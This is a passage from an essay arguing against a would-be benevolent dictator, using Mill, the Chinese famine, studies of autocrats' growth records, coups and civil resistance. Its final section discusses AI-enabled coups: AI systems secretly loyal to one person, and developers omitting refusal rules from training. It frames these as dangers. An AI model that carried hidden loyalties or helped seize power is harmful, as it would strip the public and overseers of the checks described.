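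Mill then granted all of this for the sake of argument and asked what kind of people would live under such a ruler. He answered that few people think about public affairs when their thoughts can have no effect, and that people who can do nothing for their country stop caring about it. Mill considered the improvement of the people themselves the main element of good government, so a despot who gave them excellent laws and low taxes would still have left out the most important part. This objection bears on premise 2 because the majority also loses something when the leader takes power, so a reformer who counts only the minority's losses underestimates the harm.

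Mill argued that if a despot allowed a free press, elected councils and schools, as a defender might say a good one would, the public would soon form its own opinions and at some point turn against him. He could then give way and become a constitutional king, suppress public opinion, or live in lasting conflict with his people. Education has the same effect, since people who learn to think will want control of their own lives. On this argument, a despot can do the most valuable things for his people only if he prepares to give up absolute power.

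Mill thought that in an extreme emergency a free nation could give someone absolute power for a strictly limited time, provided that he used all of it to remove the obstacles to the nation's freedom. His examples were Solon of Athens and Pittacus of Mytilene, lawgivers of the sixth century BC. The reformer in the worked example does not qualify, because nobody gave him the power, he sets no date for returning it, and he begins by taking away the freedom of 100,000 people.

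Parts of Mill's case are weak. He wrote that for every despot who now and then reforms an abuse, ninety-nine do nothing but create them, but he gave no evidence for the figure. He also made a large exception to his principles. In *On Liberty* he had called despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it, and he worked for decades for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. If people learn to govern themselves by taking part in government, this exception is hard to defend. Any ruler could also use it as an excuse by claiming that his people are not yet ready to govern themselves.

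### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Even a well-meaning ruler makes mistakes, and may be the last to hear of them. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) describes what the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. People who fear punishment withhold bad news, so the ruler lacks information he needs to survive. Blattman and his co-authors expect the problem to be worse when one person or a small group decides everything, partly because such rulers may prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones.

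The case for a benevolent ruler requires someone who judges better than an elected government by enough to make up for the loss of voters' corrections. Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy lasts 20 years, adding one unit of well-being a year if it works and subtracting one if it doesn't. An elected government chooses well 60 per cent of the time, and voters make it drop failures after four years. Its policies have an expected value of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 4, or 10.4 units. A ruler who never drops a policy would have to choose well 76 per cent of the time to match that. If voters also mistakenly drop half of the good policies after four years, the expected value falls to 5.6 units, but the ruler would still have to choose well 64 per cent of the time to match it.

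During the Great Leap Forward, China's leaders failed to correct a policy that led to a famine. In 1958 Mao Zedong set out to industrialise China within a few years. The government moved farmers into communes and sent many of them to make steel, while local officials competed to report record harvests. The government then used those reports to decide how much grain to take from the villages. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy at a party meeting. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against people who shared Peng's doubts, and the policy continued into the following year. Estimates of the famine's death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million.

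Several economists have traced much of the disaster to policy, though bad weather also played a part. Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang (2005) attributed about 33 per cent of the collapse in grain output to moving resources out of farming, and another 28 per cent to the government taking too much grain. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) estimated that the 1959 harvest was large enough to prevent mass starvation. They also found that more people died in regions that produced more food per person, and explained this by the government's failure to adjust its demands when harvests fell short. The records are poor, but both studies imply that better information and a quicker change of policy would have saved many lives. According to Rizio and Skali, later studies find that growth and human capital (people's education, skills and health) were still damaged decades afterwards.

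The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because journalists report hunger and governments fear losing elections. Defenders of Mao's China can cite his 1989 calculation with Jean Drèze that India's ordinary death rate, which was higher than China's, caused more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had. Democracy had helped India prevent famine but had not made it provide basic health care for everyone. This is a serious point about what elected governments can neglect, but it doesn't justify the Great Leap Forward, because China lowered its death rate through clinics, vaccination and better nutrition, and the famine contributed to none of these.

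### The ruler's conduct and the ruler's heirs

The second half of premise 5 is that the leader will use power as promised. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and their colleagues ran experiments on how power affects leaders. They made some participants leaders, who divided real money between themselves and their followers. A leader could choose an option that served the group, or an antisocial one that increased the leader's own earnings but reduced the group's total. The researchers varied how many followers and options each leader had.

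In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders made more antisocial choices when they had more followers or more options. The second, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. People who scored higher for honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone were the most corrupt.

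Because the researchers assigned the power, the result cannot be due to selfish people seeking power. But the sums were small, and the subjects had no cause to serve. A leader who believes in land reform may resist temptations that a subject does not, though a dictator faces far greater temptations for much longer. Rizio and Skali describe Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire from 1965 to 1997 and amassed about $5 billion while his country's income per person fell by more than half. In 1977 his relatives took $71 million from the national bank for their own use.

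Even if a reformer keeps every promise, someone else will eventually inherit the power. Mill thought that nearly two generations of mild rule under Augustus left Romans too submissive to rebel against the cruel Tiberius. Suppose a good ruler adds one unit of well-being a year for 20 years, and the same powers last another 80 years under successors. If only one successor in three is equally good and the others each subtract a unit a year, the successors will on average destroy a net 27 units or so, more than the 20 the founder created. A founder can reduce this risk by restoring elections, but each year of delay raises the chance of dying first.

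A dictator's old age is a problem even before the succession. *No Country for Old Men* presents a model in which a dictator who expects less time in power has less reason to leave resources for later, so the economy grows more slowly. Data on dictators from 116 countries support the prediction. The argument that even a selfish dictator will want the economy to grow, because he will share in the proceeds, therefore becomes weaker as he ages or loses his grip on power.

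### Rivals who are equally sure

A leader who claims a right to seize power because he is confident he would use it well has to allow others the same claim. Suppose a socialist, a nationalist, a religious reformer and a general are each 75 per cent sure that their own programme for the country is the only one that would do more good than harm. At most one of them can be right, so at most 25 per cent of these beliefs are true. Each knows that the other three are just as sure, so none of them can reasonably stay 75 per cent sure without some evidence that the others lack.

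The reformer may answer that the argument for sacrifice permits only a leader whose estimates are correct to act, and that he is that leader. This is consistent as a claim about what makes an act right, but his rivals will claim the same permission, and the argument gives nobody else a reason to prefer his claim to theirs. The unilateralist's curse arises even among people who share the same goals, which the reformer and his rivals do not. Each successful seizure of power also gives the losers a grievance and an example to follow. The reformer could instead try to convince people outside his party that his evidence is better, for example through an election, which does not require interning the people who disagree.

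### Dictators and economic growth

Dewey asked revolutionaries to judge methods by what they produce. The best long-run records for judging dictatorship are of economic growth. Rizio and Skali studied 133 countries between 1858 and 2010, using 8,431 annual observations. They estimated how far growth under each autocrat differed from the average, leaving out rulers who lasted only one year. At the statistical threshold they chose, luck alone should make 2.5 per cent of rulers look unusually good and 2.5 per cent look unusually bad.

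| Autocrats included | Unusually high growth | Unusually low growth |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from luck alone | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| All 661 autocrats | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| All, adjusted for the chance of a change of leader | 1.6% | 15.5% |
| Only those in power for more than ten years | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Only those in the most autocratic regimes | 4.7% | 5.8% |

Of all 661 autocrats, about 22 had unusually high growth. Chance alone would produce about 17, and the difference is not statistically significant. About 45 had unusually low growth. Rizio and Skali also compared growth before and after the high-growth autocrats took office and found no significant change, which suggests that many of them took over economies that were already growing well. Growth fell after the low-growth autocrats took office.

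Good dictators could still exist despite these results, because growth varies so much from year to year that the test would miss many rulers who raised it slightly. The definition of an autocrat also includes leaders of partly democratic countries. In the most autocratic regimes, good performers were somewhat more common than expected by chance, although the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.09). But the record of past dictators does not stand out enough from luck to support a leader's request for unchecked power.

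Acemoglu and his co-authors studied what happened when countries changed their form of government, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 that include 122 changes to democracy and 71 away from it. Countries often become democratic just after a slump and might have recovered under any government, so the researchers adjusted for each country's recent income and lasting characteristics. They estimated that 25 years after becoming democratic, a country has about 20 per cent higher income per person than it would have had otherwise, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

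They got similar results with two other methods, one of which used waves of democratisation in a region to predict when a country's political system would change. But all these methods rely on assumptions that nobody can fully test. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, a comment on their article, Eberhardt showed that dropping a small number of observations could change the results. Using different methods, he found a positive effect about half as large. Even if democracy had no effect on growth, supporters of a benevolent ruler would lose their main economic argument, which requires dictatorship to do better than democracy.

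Economic growth also differs between kinds of dictatorship. Blattman and colleagues separated personalist autocracies, where one person or a small elite holds the kind of power the reformer wants, from institutionalised ones, where a party, legislature or military organisation limits the ruler. Between 1961 and 2010, annual growth averaged 2.4 per cent in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. Over fifty years, an extra percentage point of growth a year makes a country 64 per cent richer than it would otherwise be. When the researchers adjusted for earlier income and tried many ways of classifying regimes, they did not always find that autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, but whenever they did, the personalist regimes accounted for the difference.

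All these figures measure income, so they hardly reflect a prisoner's suffering. Dictators can also exaggerate their own statistics.

### What harm contributed in Singapore

Singapore is the usual counterexample. Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister from 1959 to 1990, and income per person rose from about $500 at independence in 1965 to about $12,000 in 1990, not adjusted for inflation. His government also detained opponents without trial. In February 1963 the police arrested more than a hundred people in Operation Coldstore, including leaders of the main left-wing opposition party. The authorities said they were preventing a communist takeover, a claim historians still dispute.

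A defender could argue that these arrests made the growth possible by weakening militant unions and reassuring foreign companies. The claim is hard to refute, because nobody can know how Singapore would have developed without them. But Singapore also had an excellent port, honest officials, good schools and a large public housing programme, none of which required political prisoners. The government arrested Chia Thye Poh, a former member of parliament, in 1966 and held him without trial for 23 years. By the end, the country had long been rich and stable, and it is difficult to see what his detention added. South Korea and Taiwan, which had also grown quickly under authoritarian governments, kept growing after they became democratic.

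Singapore is also a poor model for personal rule. Blattman and colleagues use it as an example of an institutionalised autocracy, because power belonged to a ruling party and not only to its leader. Lee held elections and handed over the office of prime minister, so a ruler who plans to close the courts and govern alone is not following his example.

### Coups that lead to elections

A leader who wants to seize power only long enough to introduce democracy has a better case, which Mill might have accepted. *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans, 2013) found that the great majority of successful coups before the Cold War ended in 1991 put lasting rulers in power, but that most later ones led to competitive elections. *Electoral Reversals*, an earlier draft of the article, put the share of later coups that led to elections at 74 per cent.

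Goemans (2014), summarizing the research in *A coup for democracy?*, attributes the change to foreign aid. After the Soviet Union collapsed, poor countries depended more on Western aid, and Western governments began to withhold it after a coup unless the new rulers held elections. This gave plotters who could not have won an election less reason to attempt a coup. General Salou Djibo, who took power in Niger in 2010, held elections after securing immunity for himself and his fellow plotters. If this explanation is right, many of these leaders gave up power because outsiders could penalize them for keeping it, so their example does not support trusting a leader whom nobody can put under pressure.

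An election is also not the same as democracy, and a coup against an elected government can lead to an election that only restores what the coup destroyed. *Are coups good for democracy?*, a 2016 paper by Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues, therefore looked only at coups against dictatorships, using data on 285 dictatorships from 1950 to 2015. Up to 1989, 14 per cent of successful coups led to democracy within two years, rising to 40 per cent afterwards. But a new dictatorship was still the most common result, following 56 per cent of coups during the Cold War and 50 per cent after it. Repression tended to increase when one dictatorship replaced another.

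The researchers found no statistically significant link between coups and democracy when they compared years with and without recent coups under the same dictatorship. The political scientist Michael Miller reanalysed the data and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They disagree largely over whether to compare years within one dictatorship or across a country's whole history. Even at the recent rate of 40 per cent, most coups against dictators do not quickly lead to democracy, so neither side's figures justify relying on a plotter's promise of it.

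Portugal's 1974 coup is an example of a good one. On 25 April, junior officers who were tired of fighting colonial wars in Africa overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted more than four decades. Crowds came out to support the officers, who took the capital almost without violence, though the secret police shot four people dead. Portugal elected a constituent assembly a year later and adopted a democratic constitution in 1976. The transition was turbulent, with seizures of property and another attempted coup, and the hasty withdrawal from Africa left Angola in civil war.

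None of that suffering brought about democracy in Portugal. The officers succeeded because few soldiers would fight for the old government. They did not need to intern a minority, and the elections gave citizens a way to remove whoever held power next. The coup is therefore evidence that force can sometimes end unchecked rule, but it does not support the reformer's plan to establish such rule by force.

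### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

Premise 4 fails if people can reach the same goal with less harm. Stephan and Chenoweth compared major violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in their 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*. Nonviolent campaigns achieved their stated political goals 53 per cent of the time, and violent ones 26 per cent.

They gave two main explanations. More people will join a strike or a boycott than an armed revolt, which puts more pressure on the government. Violence against unarmed people also tends to backfire, because soldiers and officials are more willing to change sides when the protesters do not threaten to kill them, and foreign governments are more likely to impose sanctions.

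Later researchers have cast doubt on the size of this advantage. *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) added cases from the nineteenth century and others that earlier researchers had missed, and put the success rate of nonviolent campaigns at 48 per cent. A reply, *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, disputes some of the first paper's assessments but accepts that it raises valuable points. The most awkward gap in the data is failed peaceful movements. Historians usually record a peaceful movement that brings down a government but may never hear of one that ends after a few marches, whereas a failed armed revolt leaves more evidence.

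Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, tested how much such missing failures would matter. He repeated the eight main statistical analyses in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, which used 323 campaigns. In three of them, the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant on its own. In the most detailed analysis that still showed a significant effect, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign usually made the effect non-significant. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, conclude that some results were misreported and that the data give no clear basis for claiming that nonviolence has a large advantage. Neither paper found that violence works better.

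That is enough to cast doubt on premise 4, because violence does harm whether or not it succeeds. In the reformer case, internment does 2 million units of harm. Suppose that a peaceful campaign would bring the same gains if it succeeded and the same losses to the majority if it failed. Internment would then have to be about ten percentage points more likely to succeed just to make up for the harm in the camps. This research provides no evidence that violence has that large an advantage.

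The comparison is imperfect, since most of these campaigns opposed governments or occupiers and did not aim to give one leader unchecked power. Some governments also crush peaceful movements immediately. A leader in such a country might show that only force can succeed, but that would justify force against the government, not interning people who have no part in the repression.

### Rule without human helpers

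Strikes and desertions can stop a ruler only if the ruler needs workers and soldiers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this need, which even dictators now have. If AI systems loyal to one person could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, that person could take power without winning over many people and then discard even close allies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn that developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, or that a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. They recommend rules against helping with coups, independent audits, and sharing powerful systems among several institutions. Their scenario requires AI that surpasses leading human experts at tasks such as planning and cyberattacks, and institutions willing to give it real control.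 If both conditions were met, premise 5 would be weaker still, because a ruler who needed nobody's cooperation would have less reason to keep any promise.

Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, responds to the same danger. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. If Claude becomes convinced that helping someone gain outsized power would be beneficial, it should treat this as a strong sign that someone has manipulated it or that its reasoning has gone wrong. Yudkowsky proposed a similar rule for humans because they are biased in their own favour. An AI system might lack that bias and still need the rule, since the person asking for help may have chosen the evidence it sees. But the safeguard works only if training makes the model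 follow it, and a would-be ruler who controlled the training could leave it out.
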